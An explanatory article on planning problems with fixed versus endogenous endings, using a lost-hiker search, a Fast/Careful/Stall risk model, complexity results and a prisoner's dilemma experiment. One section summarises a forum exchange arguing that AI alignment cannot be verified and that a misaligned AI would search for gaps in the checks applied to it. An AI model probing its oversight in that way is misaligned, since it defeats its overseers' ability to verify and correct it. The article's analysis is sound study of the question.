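# Fixed horizons and endogenous termination: why a time limit does not make a control problem tractable

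## What decides when a decision problem ends?

In the mathematics of planning, a problem has a *fixed horizon* if nobody's choices can change its number of steps. It has *endogenous termination* if its length depends on what happens, and therefore on what the decision-maker does. A written exam lasts three hours whatever the candidates write, while a tennis match lasts until one player has won enough sets. Researchers in operations research, control theory, economics and artificial intelligence study both kinds of problem, largely with the same models.

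The difference between a fixed horizon and endogenous termination has become part of an argument about AI. Some people who worry about advanced AI picture a dangerous transition period, perhaps already under way, after which the world settles into a stable condition, good or bad. If the transition is short, it seems natural to treat it as a problem with a fixed end date and hope that this makes the mathematics simpler. Whether that is justified depends on a few definitions, which the example of a search for a lost hiker can introduce.

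### The parts of a decision problem

A missing hiker is either in a valley or on a ridge. A rescue team can search one of the two each day. If it searches the one where she is, it has a 50% chance of finding her that day.

A *state* is a description of the system at one moment. This search has three: the hiker is in the valley, she is on the ridge, or the team has found her. An *action* is something the decision-maker can do at a step, here "search the valley" or "search the ridge". For each state and action, the model gives the probability of every possible next state. Events outside the team's control, such as the hiker wandering from one place to the other, also change the state. *Decision-Theoretic Planning* (Boutilier, Dean and Hanks, 1999), a survey of such models, calls these *exogenous events*, and modellers usually include their effects in the same probabilities. A model with these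 parts, plus a reward for good states and a cost for actions, is a *Markov decision process*, or MDP. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the present state contains everything about the past that helps to predict the next state. If the hiker's chances depend on how many days she has gone without food, the state has to include that number.

A *policy* is a rule that assigns an action to each possible history of observations. In an MDP the decision-maker sees the current state, and as long as rewards add up over time, a policy needs only that state and the step number. The rescue team does not know where the hiker is, so its problem is a *partially observable* Markov decision process, or POMDP, in which the decision-maker sees only signals about the state. Those signals can be wrong. In the running example in Boutilier and colleagues' survey, an office robot's mailbox sensor misses waiting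 mail 8 per cent of the time and reports mail in an empty box 5 per cent of the time.

Even a day without a signal is informative. Suppose the hiker stays where she is, and the team begins with a probability of 0.6 that she is in the valley and 0.4 that she is on the ridge. The team searches the valley and finds nothing. Before the search, the probability that she was in the valley and the team would miss her was 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. The probability that she is in the valley is now 0.3/(0.3 + 0.4), or about 0.43, so the ridge has become the better place to look. A POMDP policy must take this kind of update into account after every possible sequence of signals. A team that searches the valley, then the ridge, then the valley again finds her within three days with probability 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.15 = 0.65.

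### Four kinds of ending

So far nothing in the model fixes how long the search lasts. There are four possibilities.

| What ends the problem | In the search for the hiker | Can the team's policy change the timing? |
|---|---|---|
| A known date | The helicopter contract runs out after the third day | No |
| A random date that no action affects | A storm closes the hills, on a day that nobody can foresee | No |
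| Entry into a state | The team finds the hiker | Yes |
| A choice to stop | The team leader calls off the search | Yes |

A known date and a random storm are both examples of *exogenous termination*, because no action affects their timing, even when it is uncertain. Finding the hiker and calling off the search are examples of endogenous termination. Termination is endogenous if changing only the policy can change the probability of ending on any given day. The storm is equally likely to come on the first day whether the team starts in the valley or on the ridge, but the team finds the hiker that day with probability 0.3 if it starts in the valley and 0.2 if it starts on the ridge.

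The state "found" is an *absorbing state*, which *Optimal Cost Almost-sure Reachability in POMDPs* (Chatterjee, Chmélik and colleagues, 2014) defines as a state from which every action leads back to the same state with probability 1. An absorbing state can also be a bad outcome. If the hiker dies before the team arrives, the process has entered a *trap*, a state or set of states from which it can no longer reach the goal. The modeller can represent a choice to stop in the same way, by adding an action, "call off the search", that leads to its own absorbing state.

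An ending is endogenous when actions change the chance of reaching it at a given step. An absorbing state in the model is not enough to show this, because a modeller can write the date into the state ("third evening, hiker on the ridge") and then describe even a known date as entry into a state. Boutilier and colleagues mention adding the clock time to the state, which increases the number of states.

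The mathematical term that covers all four endings is *stopping time*. A stopping time is a step, possibly random, such that at every moment the history so far shows whether that step has come. "The day on which the team finds the hiker" qualifies, because on any evening the record of the search shows whether she has been found. "The day before the storm" does not, because nobody can be sure on that day that the storm will come the next. A fixed date is the simplest stopping time, because it falls on the same step in every history. The instruction "search for three days or until you find her" also defines a stopping time, which is the earlier of the two days and so never later than the third.

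When the state is hidden, whether a time is a stopping time depends on which history is used. Boutilier and colleagues distinguish the *system trajectory*, the states the system actually passed through, from the *observable history*, what the decision-maker saw and did. Suppose the hiker finds her own way to a road, catches a bus and goes home without telling anyone. The day she reached safety is a stopping time with respect to the trajectory but not with respect to the observable history, and the team may go on searching for a week. A policy can depend only on the observable history, so the team can follow the rule "stop when she is safe" only if it can tell from its observations that she is safe.

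### Finite, infinite and indefinite horizons

The *horizon* of a problem is the number of steps over which a policy counts as good or bad. In a *finite-horizon* problem this is a number T that the modeller sets beforehand. Write s_t for the state at step t and a_t for the action, with R for rewards and C for costs. The value of one complete history is then

[R(s_0) − C(s_0, a_0)] + … + [R(s_{T−1}) − C(s_{T−1}, a_{T−1})] + R(s_T).

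The last term is the reward for the state the process is in at step T. It is an ordinary reward unless what happens after step T matters. In that case, this single number has to represent the value of everything that comes afterwards, and it is called a *terminal value*.

In an *infinite-horizon* problem, the process runs forever. The total reward may then be infinite for both good and mediocre policies, so it cannot be used to compare them. The most common remedy is to multiply the reward at step t by γ^t, where the *discount factor* γ is at least 0 and less than 1, so that later rewards count for less. Another is to compare policies by their average reward per step.

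The search without a deadline is neither of these, because the team will stop when it finds the hiker, which might be tomorrow or in three weeks. Boutilier and colleagues report the name *indefinite horizon* for problems that take a finite number of steps, where the decision-maker doesn't know the number in advance. They add that such a problem generally cannot be rewritten as one with a fixed finite horizon unless someone can bound in advance the number of steps needed to reach the goal. Chatterjee and colleagues give the same reason for distinguishing the task of reaching a target from a finite-horizon one, and note that different paths reach the target at different times.

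A bound on how long a problem lasts is a much stronger condition than a low average duration. Suppose a search team knows that a lost hiker is in a valley and has an even chance of finding her each day. The search takes two days on average, and the chance of it lasting more than ten days is 1 in 1,024. But the chance of it lasting longer than any given number of days is above zero, so its length has no bound.

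If every day of searching costs something, and there is any chance that the team searches forever without finding the hiker, the expected total cost is infinite. Chatterjee and colleagues therefore compare costs only among policies that reach the target with probability 1. When no such policy exists, one can instead maximise the probability of ever reaching the target, an objective called *goal reachability*. Its formal definition includes every infinite path on which a target state occurs at some step, however late.

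### When a random ending amounts to a discount

One sort of uncertainty about the ending is mathematically harmless. Suppose that at the end of every day a storm closes the hills with probability 1 − γ, the same each day, whatever the team has done and whatever it has found so far. Let r_t be the reward that a policy would be expected to earn on day t if there were no storms, counting the first day as day 0. The team earns the day-0 reward for certain. It earns the day-1 reward only if no storm came the night before, which has probability γ, and the day-2 reward only if two nights passed without a storm, which has probability γ². The expected total is therefore

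r_0 + γr_1 + γ²r_2 + γ³r_3 + …

and this is exactly the discounted sum for a search that goes on for ever. Boutilier and colleagues give the example of a robot that can break down at any moment. With γ = 0.9, the storm has a one-in-ten chance of coming each night, the season lasts ten days on average, and a reward that would fall on the eleventh day counts for 0.9^10, or about 35 per cent of its face value.

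So a planner who faces this kind of random ending can ignore it and discount instead, without changing any policy's expected value. This holds only for expected totals. Individual seasons still vary a great deal in length, which matters to anyone who cares about more than the average. The derivation also assumes that the search does not affect the chance of a storm. If that chance rose towards autumn, the weights would no longer be powers of a single number, but they would still be the same for every policy. If the team's actions changed the chance that the season ended, the weights would depend on the policy, and no discount factor chosen beforehand could replace them.

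### The dispute over a short period of danger

These distinctions were at issue in an exchange on LessWrong, an online forum where AI is a frequent topic. The exchange began on 19 January 2026, when Blee-Goldman posted *Everybody Wants to Rule the Future*, an essay on longtermism, and continued in the comments over the following weeks. Longtermism is the view that the effects of present actions on the far future carry very great moral weight. Blee-Goldman (2026) argued that even with perfect probabilities for every possible future, no general method could establish which of two interventions has the higher expected value in the long run.

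David Johnston, a commenter, objected that longtermists often assume a transient period of instability, perhaps about now, followed by a stable state, rather than an endless struggle. That seemed to him "no harder than a finite-horizon problem terminating when stability is achieved". He said he had not looked into the theorems behind the essay, and he raised a possible difficulty for his own view, that the most valuable outcomes might lie in the unstable regimes, so betting on stability would mean giving them up. Blee-Goldman asked whether he meant the short period as an empirical claim or a formal one. Johnston answered that it was an empirical hypothesis, but he thought it might have formal consequences because it could place the problem in a smaller and more tractable class.

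Johnston's phrase joins two kinds of ending, since a finite horizon is a date and the achievement of stability is entry into a state. Blee-Goldman replied that the expected length of a process is different from the condition that ends it. He compared a finite-horizon problem to a "for loop" in programming, which repeats a set number of times, as in running a process for ten years. Making AI safe, he held, is a "while loop", which repeats until a condition holds, in this case until alignment is guaranteed. An AI system is aligned if it reliably pursues what its makers intend. When the while loop stops depends on the trajectory, and in particular on when it enters an absorbing state. He named two such states, utopia and paperclips, the latter after a thought experiment in which an AI turns everything it can reach into paperclips. Even if we expect the process to take ten years, the question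 is still which policy leads to utopia rather than paperclips.

He then described choosing a policy that leads to utopia as a goal-reachability problem with a hidden state. He cited a theorem published by Madani, Hanks and Condon in 2003, which shows that whether some policy reaches the goal with more than a given probability is *undecidable*, meaning that no algorithm answers the question correctly in every case. He argued that knowing the period will end at some point does not help anyone verify which policy makes it end well.

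He then considered two ways round this. In the first, a planner might give up on finding the best policy in advance and watch for the goal, stopping when it arrives. Blee-Goldman replied that recognising the goal is also undecidable, because it means checking how a complex program will behave, and he cited Rice's theorem, a classical result about the limits of such checks. He added that AI safety is an especially bad case, since a misaligned AI would be searching for gaps in the checking procedure.

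The other workaround is to end the problem by decree after ten years and assign a terminal value to whatever state the world is in by then. In his view, this only moves the difficulty. To set the terminal value accurately, the planner has to estimate how likely it is that the world at the cut-off is really safe and does not merely look safe, which he said is the same undecidable question. He also predicted that a planner who sets the terminal value by a rule of thumb will be biased towards early, visible stability, even of a poor kind such as totalitarianism, over the uncertainty of carrying on. He concluded that longtermists must either prove that their problems belong to some special class that algorithms can handle, or admit that they are relying on rules of thumb, which in his view carry no special authority over what people ought to do.

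Blee-Goldman agreed that some long-term risks are easier to plan for. This is so if the period of instability passes by itself, as a snowstorm does, if people can verify with certainty that they have achieved the goal, and if nothing is working against them. He thought deflecting an asteroid that astronomers have already found fits these conditions quite well, because the horizon is finite, observers can see the state, and there is no adversary. AI alignment, in his account, has all four features that make planning harder: an endogenous ending, a hidden state, an adversary, and a goal defined by how a complicated system behaves.

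Johnston called the reply broadly reasonable. But he observed that most real decisions involve a hidden state, so the same results would seem to count against almost any realistic argument from expected value. He asked what could justify public choices better, and Blee-Goldman said he did not know.

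## How does the best plan change when actions affect the ending?

The exchange between Johnston and Blee-Goldman was about problems in which the true state of the world is hidden. But whether a problem ends on a fixed date or when a condition is met changes the best plan even when the state is visible, and the mathematics is easier to follow in that case. So we assume for now that the planner always knows the current state.

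Take a dangerous period that ends either in lasting safety or in catastrophe, with no way back from either. Safety is the goal and catastrophe is a trap. Each year the planner takes one of three actions, with these invented probabilities:

| Action | Safety that year (a) | Catastrophe that year (h) | Period continues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 0.18 | 0.02 | 0.80 |
| Careful | 0.048 | 0.002 | 0.95 |
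| Stall | 0 | 0.001 | 0.999 |

Fast might represent a crash programme, Careful a slower programme with more checks, and Stall a freeze on all progress. Economic models of risk over time often let such probabilities change from year to year, but constant probabilities make the calculations shorter.

Suppose the planner takes the same action every year. The period is still going at the start of year n with probability (1 − a − h)^(n−1), so safety arrives in exactly that year with probability a(1 − a − h)^(n−1). Adding this up over all years gives the probability of ever reaching safety:

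a + a(1 − a − h) + a(1 − a − h)² + … = a/(a + h).

Dropping the factor a from the same sum gives the average length of the period, 1/(a + h). Fast therefore has a 90% chance (0.18/0.20) of reaching safety, and the period lasts 5 years on average. Careful has a 96% chance, but the period lasts 20 years on average. Stall never reaches safety, and catastrophe comes after an average of 1,000 years.

### Three aims and three policies

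A planner with a ten-year horizon would use different probabilities. The probability that the period ends within T years is 1 − (1 − a − h)^T. Multiplying this by a/(a + h) gives the probability that it ends in safety within that time.

| Aim | Fast | Careful | Stall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ever safe | **90%** | **96%** (best) | 0 |
| Safe by year ten | **80.3%** (best) | 38.5% | 0 |
| No catastrophe by year ten | 91.1% | 98.4% | **99.0%** (best) |

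Each aim has a different best policy, although the world and the actions are the same. The two ten-year aims lead to different policies because they score a world still in danger at year ten differently. Under Careful, the world after ten years is safe with probability 38.5%, ruined with probability 1.6%, and still in danger with probability 59.9%. "Safe by year ten" counts that 59.9% as failure (a terminal value of 0), and "no catastrophe by year ten" counts it as success (a terminal value of 1).

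The average length of the period also depends on the policy. Someone who forecasts that the danger will last about five years has in effect assumed that the planner will choose Fast. If the planner reads the forecast and switches to Careful, the forecast is wrong by a factor of four.

Even a correct forecast of the period's length can leave out what matters most. An action with a = 0.09 and h = 0.01 and one with a = h = 0.05 both end the period with probability 0.1 each year, so the average length is ten years in both cases. The full distribution of lengths is also the same. For instance, the period lasts more than ten years with probability 0.9^10, or about 35%, under either action. But the first action leads to safety 90% of the time and the second only 50%, which supports Blee-Goldman on this point.

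### Planning back from a date

With a fixed horizon, the standard way to find the best policy is *backward induction*. The planner solves the last step, then uses the answer to solve the step before it, and so on back to the present. Write V_k(s) for the best expected value that the planner can get from state s with k steps left, and P(s′ | s, a) for the probability that action a leads from s to s′. In the notation of rewards and costs,

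V_0(s) = R(s), and V_k(s) = max over a of [R(s) − C(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) V_{k−1}(s′)],

where the sum runs over all possible next states s′.

For the aim "safe by year T", actions cost nothing and only the final state counts, with a value of 1 for safety and 0 for anything else. Let W_k be the best probability of reaching safety within k years, starting in the dangerous period. Then W_0 = 0, and W_k is the largest of

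- 0.18 + 0.80 W_{k−1} (Fast),
- 0.048 + 0.95 W_{k−1} (Careful),
- 0.999 W_{k−1} (Stall).

With one year left, Fast gives a 0.18 chance of success and Careful gives 0.048. With two years left, Fast gives 0.18 + 0.80 × 0.18 = 0.324 and Careful gives 0.048 + 0.95 × 0.18 = 0.219. Choosing Careful first lowers the chance of success that year by 0.132 but raises the chance of continuing to the next year by 0.15. Careful is therefore the better first move only when W_{k−1}, the chance of success with the remaining years, exceeds 0.132 / 0.15 = 0.88. Always choosing Fast gives a 0.8797 chance of success with 17 years left and 0.8838 with 18, so Careful becomes the best first move when 19 or more years are left.

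A planner with a thirty-year deadline should therefore choose Careful for twelve years and Fast for the last eighteen. This plan succeeds by the deadline with probability 91.9%, compared with 89.9% for Fast throughout and 75.4% for Careful throughout. The planner switches in year 13 to an action with ten times the annual risk of catastrophe, even though the world is in the same state as in year 12. Switching to Fast makes sense if something outside anyone's control removes the chance of success after year 30, but if the date is only a forecast or a convenient place to stop calculating, the switch results from how the planner formulated the problem.

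The aim "no catastrophe by year T" follows the same recursion, except that the dangerous period has a starting value of 1 instead of 0. Under this aim, Stall is the best first move with up to 21 years left, and Careful is best with 22 or more. Careful is therefore best under both aims when the deadline is distant, at least in the early years. This isn't true of a ten-year deadline, so in this example the choice of aim matters most when the horizon is short.

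### Planning for a goal without a date

Without a deadline, backward induction has no last step to start from. The planner instead looks for numbers that are consistent with each other. Let V(s) be the highest probability of ever reaching the goal from state s. Then V = 1 at the goal, V = 0 in a trap, and in every other state

V(s) = max over a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′).

This is the *reachability equation*. The number of steps left does not appear in it, and the best policy does not need it either. A planner who is still in the dangerous period next year will face exactly the same problem as today, so there is no reason to act differently. As Chatterjee, Quatmann and colleagues (2025), in *Fixed Point Certificates for Reachability and Expected Rewards in MDPs*, point out, a policy that depends only on the current state and involves no randomness is enough to achieve the maximum. In the example,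 the equation for the dangerous period is

V = max {0.18 + 0.80V, 0.048 + 0.95V, 0.999V},

and its only solution is V = 0.96. At that value Fast gives 0.948, Careful 0.96 and Stall 0.959, so the best policy is Careful every year, however long the period lasts.

Larger problems need an algorithm, usually *value iteration*. In the version that *Monte Carlo Tree Search for Verifying Reachability in Markov Decision Processes* (2018) describes, the planner starts with V = 1 at the goal and 0 everywhere else, puts these values into the right-hand side of the equation, and repeats the step with the results. After k rounds, each state's value is the best probability of reaching the goal within k steps. Value iteration is therefore backward induction with the deadline extended by one year each round. In the example, for any deadline of 19 years or more, the best plan is to choose Careful until eighteen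 years remain and Fast from then on. Each extra year delays the switch to Fast by a year, so in the limit the planner never chooses Fast.

Deciding when to stop the calculation is hard because a small change in one round doesn't mean the numbers have settled. In the example, round 18 raises the probability by only 0.4 percentage points, to 88.4%. A planner who stopped there would recommend Fast, although Careful achieves 96%. According to *Learning Algorithms for Verification of Markov Decision Processes* (2024), until about a decade earlier, value iteration in popular software gave only lower bounds on the true probability and had no reliable stopping rule.

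One remedy is to run a second calculation from above, starting at 1 everywhere except in the trap. In the example, this gives the best probabilities of "no catastrophe by year k", which fall towards 96% as the probabilities of "safe by year k" rise towards it. After 58 rounds the two are at 96.3% and 95.0%, and the true answer must lie between them. In *Tools at the Frontiers of Quantitative Verification*, Andriushchenko, Bork and colleagues (2024) class problems of this kind with a visible state among the basic ones that various software tools can solve, but say that tools for partially observable models are in their infancy.

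### A harmless delay

The calculation from above worked because Stall carries a small risk. Suppose instead that stalling is perfectly safe, so that h = 0 and the world simply stays as it is. The equation becomes

V = max {0.18 + 0.80V, 0.048 + 0.95V, V}.

Now every number from 0.96 to 1 is a solution. For example, at 0.98, Fast gives 0.964, Careful gives 0.979, and Stall gives 0.98, so the equation holds. But a planner who trusted this number would stall every year and never reach safety. Each year's 98% chance is based only on the assumption of a 98% chance the next year.

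Value iteration from below shows why the true value is the smallest solution. Any nonnegative solution V is at least W_0. If V is at least W_{k−1}, then putting both into the right-hand side shows that V is at least W_k. So every such solution is at least the limit of the W_k, which is also a solution. Each W_k counts only success within k years, so endless postponement adds nothing to it.

Finding the smallest solution gives the correct probability, but not necessarily a policy that achieves it. At V = 0.96, Careful and Stall both give exactly 0.96, so a planner who takes any action that achieves the maximum may stall forever. The policy must also make progress towards the goal.

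A set of states in which a decision-maker can choose to stay for ever is called an *end component*. *On Piecewise Affine Reachability with Bellman Operators* (2025) explains that the equation has a unique solution in models without end components. An algorithm can check for end components in polynomial time and, if it finds any, build a model without them that has the same smallest solution. When the goal is to maximise the chance of success, the algorithm shrinks each end component to a single state if there is a way out, and counts it as failure if there is none. In the example, this amounts to deleting the harmless Stall, which leaves Fast and Careful and a unique solution of 0.96.

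Kolobov, Mausam and Weld (2012), in *A Theory of Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead Ends*, deal with the same difficulty during the calculation. When their algorithm reaches a solution, it builds a graph of all the moves that the apparently best actions allow, to check whether the solution is the true one. If it isn't, the algorithm changes the numbers and continues.

A risk-free freeze also undermines the aim of avoiding catastrophe by a date. With h = 0, Stall would be the best first move for every deadline, even one a thousand years away. Extending the deadline brings the planner closer to the right policy only if stalling is dangerous.

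### When time has a price

Another way to discourage endless delay is to assign it a cost. In a *stochastic shortest path problem*, the decision-maker tries to reach a destination at the lowest expected total cost, when the result of each move is partly random. *The Stochastic Shortest Path Problem* (2017) traces this class of problems to Eaton and Zadeh's 1962 work on pursuit, in which a pursuer tries to intercept a randomly moving target in the shortest expected time. They treated the positions of the pursuer and the target together as one state, so the pursuit became a problem of reaching a fixed destination.

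The standard results come from Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis (1991), in *An Analysis of Stochastic Shortest Path Problems*. They call a policy *proper* if it takes the same action whenever it is in the same state and reaches the destination with probability 1 from every starting state. They assume that at least one proper policy exists, and that every improper policy has an infinite expected cost from at least one starting state. Write J(s) for the lowest expected cost from state s, with J = 0 at the destination. If the number of states and actions is finite, then the equation

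J(s) = min over a of [C(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) J(s′)]

has exactly one solution. Value iteration converges to it from any starting numbers, and at least one proper policy is optimal.

The assumption about improper policies fails if waiting is free. Bertsekas and Yu (2013), in *Stochastic Shortest Path Problems Under Weak Conditions*, give an example with a single state besides the destination. Suppose leaving costs 5 and waiting costs 1 a day. The minimum total cost J must equal the smaller of 1 + J and 5, so J is 5. If waiting is free, J must equal the smaller of J and 5, and every number up to 5 is a solution. The true minimum is 0, achieved by never leaving, but value iteration can get stuck at 5 or at any other solution it starts from. Besides reflecting impatience, a small waiting cost rules out the policy of never leaving.

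Stochastic shortest path problems include fixed-horizon problems as a special case, an observation Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis credit to Derman. To convert a fixed-horizon problem, the modeller adds the number of steps left to the state and moves the process to the destination when that number reaches zero. Every policy is then proper, because every policy reaches the destination after the same number of steps. Discounted problems can also be converted, by giving every step the same small probability of jumping straight to the destination. Converting a stochastic shortest path problem into a fixed-horizon one requires the bound on the number of steps that Boutilier and colleagues mentioned.

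### When no policy is sure to succeed

None of the policies in the example is proper, because each can end in catastrophe. Kolobov and colleagues, who call a trap a *dead end*, developed their theory for such cases. If at least one policy is certain to avoid dead ends from the starting state, minimising the expected cost still makes sense. If every policy might reach one, all the expected costs may be infinite.

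Kolobov and colleagues propose two ways to handle failure. The first gives failure a finite penalty D. For example, someone with a ticket for a concert in another city might have to choose between a cheap flight with a risky connection and an expensive private jet, and missing the concert would cost them no more than the ticket was worth. The planner may also give up at any point and incur D, so no state has an expected cost higher than that of certain failure. The second treats the penalty as infinite, as for a climb of Mount Everest, where failure may mean death. The planner then maximises the probability of reaching the goal first, and uses cost only to choose among the policies that achieve that maximum.

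With a finite penalty for catastrophe, a short calculation can decide between Fast and Careful. Suppose each year of danger carries a penalty of 1 and catastrophe a penalty of D. Fast has an expected penalty of 5 + 0.1D, since the period lasts five years on average and ends in catastrophe one time in ten. Careful has an expected penalty of 20 + 0.04D. The two are equal at D = 250, so Careful is worth an average of fifteen extra years of danger only to a planner who thinks catastrophe is worse than 250 years of danger.

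Kolobov and colleagues prove that every such problem has a finite penalty above which the two approaches give the same policies. In the example, this threshold is 250. They know of no principled way to choose a high enough penalty in general, although they found it easy to guess one in practice. On 21 test problems, a penalty of 500 always gave a policy that was optimal by both standards, and the calculation was at least ten times faster than maximising the probability directly.

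Setting the penalty for failure too low can hide a large difference in risk. In an example from the same paper, one action costs 1 and reaches the goal half the time, while the other costs 3 and always reaches it. With a failure penalty of 4, both actions have an expected cost of 3, so minimizing expected cost does not favor the one that always works.

### An experiment with two kinds of ending

When several people make decisions, the rule for ending a process can also change how they treat each other. Dal Bó (2005), in *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future*, tested this with the *prisoner's dilemma*, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Defecting always earns a player more in that round, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. In one version, mutual cooperation earned each player 65 points and mutual defection 35. A player who defected against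 a cooperator earned 100 and left the other with 10.

If both players know which round is the last, backward induction predicts that they never cooperate. Nobody can retaliate after the last round, so both defect in it. Cooperating in the second-to-last round therefore cannot earn any reward, and the same reasoning carries back to the first round. If there is always a chance of another round, the threat of future retaliation can make cooperation worthwhile.

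Dal Bó recruited 390 undergraduates at the University of California, Los Angeles, who played anonymously through computers. In half of the sessions, one participant rolled a four-sided die after each round to decide whether the game would go on. The chance of another round was 0, 1/2 or 3/4, depending on the part of the session, so the expected length was one, two or four rounds. In the other sessions, the players knew the game would last exactly one, two or four rounds. No two players met in more than one game, and they received real money for their points.

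This table shows the percentage of choices that were cooperative, leaving out the first three games of each kind, when players were still learning:

| Ending rule | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Die, 3/4 chance of another round | 46.2 | 40.8 | 38.8 | 34.6 |
| Exactly four rounds | 34.6 | 21.6 | 19.0 | 10.6 |
| Die, 1/2 chance of another round | 30.9 | 26.1 | 19.9 | 12.5 |
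| Exactly two rounds | 13.3 | 6.9 | – | – |

Players cooperated more when a die decided when the game ended than when the number of rounds was fixed, even though the expected number of rounds before the first round was the same. In the last of four fixed rounds, cooperation fell to about the level of the one-round games, where it was 9% with the die and 10% without. Overestimating the game's length is unlikely to explain the difference, because 92.7% of participants in an additional experiment estimated it correctly or too low.

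The theory was less accurate about the amount of cooperation. It predicts none in games of known length, but more than a third of first-round choices in the four-round games were cooperative. Players moved towards the prediction with practice, with cooperation over all rounds of the four-round games falling from 32% in the first game to 21% in the tenth. A chance of another round does not guarantee cooperation either. *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, a later study, found that cooperation was hard to establish even among experienced players.

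Small changes in the payoffs also affected how often players cooperated. Suppose the chance of another round is 1/2, and a player's partner responds to any defection by defecting for the rest of the game. With the payoffs above, cooperating throughout earns an expected 2 × 65 = 130 points, and defecting from the start earns 100 + 35 = 135. In the other version of the game, mutual cooperation earns 75 and mutual defection 45, so cooperating throughout earns an expected 150 and defecting from the start earns 145. Both players cooperated in 3.2% of rounds in the first version and 18.8% in the second.

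Dal Bó compared a known ending date with a random one, and both were exogenous. The die was equally likely to end the game whether the players had cooperated or defected. An experiment on endogenous termination would have to make the chance of another round depend on the players' choices, for example by ending the game more often after a defection.

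## How hard is planning for a fixed number of steps?

In the example with Fast, Careful and Stall, the planner has a choice in only one state, so a little arithmetic solves it. A realistic problem may have millions of states, so it matters how quickly the computation grows with the size of the problem. Johnston was thinking of this growth when he suggested that a short period of danger might put the problem in a more tractable class.

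A problem is *decidable* if some algorithm gives the right answer in every case, however long it takes. It is *tractable* if some algorithm does so in time that grows at most polynomially with the size of the problem's description. Planning for a fixed number of steps is decidable if the model has finitely many states, actions and signals, because there are then finitely many plans and a computer could in principle evaluate each one and pick the best. Without a deadline, the problem can be undecidable when the state is hidden. But fixing the number of steps often does not make the problem tractable.

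### Five classes of problem

Suppose one algorithm takes n³ operations on a problem of size n, and another takes 2^n. On a computer that performs a billion operations a second, both finish a problem of size 20 almost instantly. At size 100, the first takes a thousandth of a second and the second takes about 40 trillion years.

Complexity theorists sort yes/no questions into classes by the time or memory they need. To turn planning into a yes/no question, they ask whether some policy has at least a given value. These are the classes that matter for planning:

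| Class | A question belongs to it if a computer can |
|---|---|
| P | answer it in polynomial time |
| NP | check a proposed proof of "yes" in polynomial time, as with a completed Sudoku |
| PSPACE | answer it with a polynomial amount of memory, however long that takes |
| EXPTIME | answer it in exponential time, meaning at most 2^(n^k) operations for some constant k |
| NEXPTIME | check a proposed proof of "yes" in exponential time, where the proof itself may be exponentially long |

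Each class contains all the classes above it, but as Bernstein, Givan and colleagues explain in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, theorists know little about which ones differ. They have proved that P is smaller than EXPTIME, and therefore than NEXPTIME. Nobody has proved that P differs from NP, or even from PSPACE, although most experts strongly believe it does.

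A problem is *hard* for a class if an efficient procedure can translate every problem in the class into it. It is *complete* for the class if it also belongs to the class. An EXPTIME-complete problem therefore has no polynomial-time algorithm, and a PSPACE-complete problem has none unless P and PSPACE are equal.

### A visible state

Planning for a short fixed horizon is easy if the planner can see the state and the model lists every state explicitly. For each step, backward induction goes through every combination of state, action and possible next state once. With 1,000 states, 10 actions and 100 steps, this takes at most 1,000 × 10 × 1,000 × 100 multiplications, or one billion, which an ordinary computer can do in seconds.

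Removing the deadline does not make the problem intractable. The true probabilities of ever reaching the goal are the smallest nonnegative numbers for which V = 1 at the goal and, in every other state, V(s) is at least Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) for every action a. In the example, Fast requires V ≥ 0.18 + 0.80V, so V must be at least 0.90. Careful requires V ≥ 0.048 + 0.95V, so V must be at least 0.96. The smallest V that satisfies both is 0.96. Finding the smallest numbers that satisfy such inequalities is *linear programming*, which can be done in polynomial time. *The Complexity of Plan Existence and Evaluation in Probabilistic Domains* (Goldsmith, Littman and Mundhenk) lists the problem as P-complete both with a polynomial limit on the number of steps and with no limit.

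### A very distant deadline

A deadline can even make the problem harder. In *On the Complexity of Value Iteration*, Balaji, Kiefer and colleagues (2018) proved that it is EXPTIME-complete to decide whether a given action is the best first move for reaching a goal within H steps, where the horizon H can be any whole number and is written in binary. The same is true for maximising expected reward over H steps. Without the deadline, the reachability problem is in P.

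Because the best move can depend on the number of steps left, the state has to include a clock. This turns a model with 1,000 states and a horizon of a million steps into one with about a billion states. Adding a zero to the horizon makes the description only one digit longer but multiplies the number of states by ten. Backward induction goes through every state, so it takes exponential time in the length of the description.

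This shows that one algorithm is slow, but not that every algorithm must be. Balaji and colleagues point out that the enlarged model is exponentially long but narrow, with one layer for each step and only as many states in each layer as in the original model. The usual proofs for compactly described problems require models that are also exponentially wide.

The proof instead relies on the size of the numbers in the calculation. For example, suppose a traveller wants to be in town on the last evening of a trip. From town she must go home the next day. From home she can drive to town, which always works, or wait for a bus that comes half the time. With one day left, she should drive. With two days left, driving would get her to town a day early and leave her at home on the last evening. She should wait for the bus instead, because if it doesn't come, she can drive the next day. Starting from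 home, her best chances with one, two, three and four days left are 1, 1/2, 1 and 3/4. The best choice keeps alternating between driving and waiting, so even with about a million days left, she needs to know whether the exact number is odd or even.

Multiplying the chance with k days left by 2^k gives the whole numbers 2, 2, 8 and 12. A short program can calculate these by repeatedly adding two numbers and taking the larger of two sums. After H rounds, the numbers can have about H binary digits, which is exponentially more than the number of digits needed to write H. Balaji and colleagues show that these digits can serve as the memory of a simulated computer. They simulate any exponential-time computation by repeating a suitable program of additions and maxima, then translate the program into an MDP whose best first move gives the answer to the computation.

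The result, which concerns choosing the best first move, settled a question about long horizons that had been open since 1987. Balaji and colleagues left open the exact complexity of deciding whether some policy achieves a given expected reward when the horizon is written in binary. Deciding whether a policy can reach the goal with probability 1 is in P if the deadline is within H steps, but PSPACE-complete if the policy must reach the goal at exactly step H.

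Planning for a short period can still be tractable when the state is visible. Ten years of daily decisions come to fewer than 4,000 steps, and backward induction can handle that many if the list of states is manageable. The theorem is an obstacle only when the number of steps, rather than the number of years, is enormous compared with the rest of the problem's description.

### A hidden state

The rescue team cannot see where the hiker is. It searches either the valley or the ridge each day for up to ten days, and continues only if it has found nothing. A plan is therefore a list of ten choices, and there are 2^10 = 1,024 possible plans. If the team also hears each evening whether anyone has seen smoke, its plan needs one decision for the first day, two for the second (one after smoke and one after no smoke), four for the third, and so on up to 512 for the tenth. That makes 1 + 2 + 4 + …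 + 512 = 1,023 decisions with two options each, so there are 2^1023 possible plans, a number with 308 digits.

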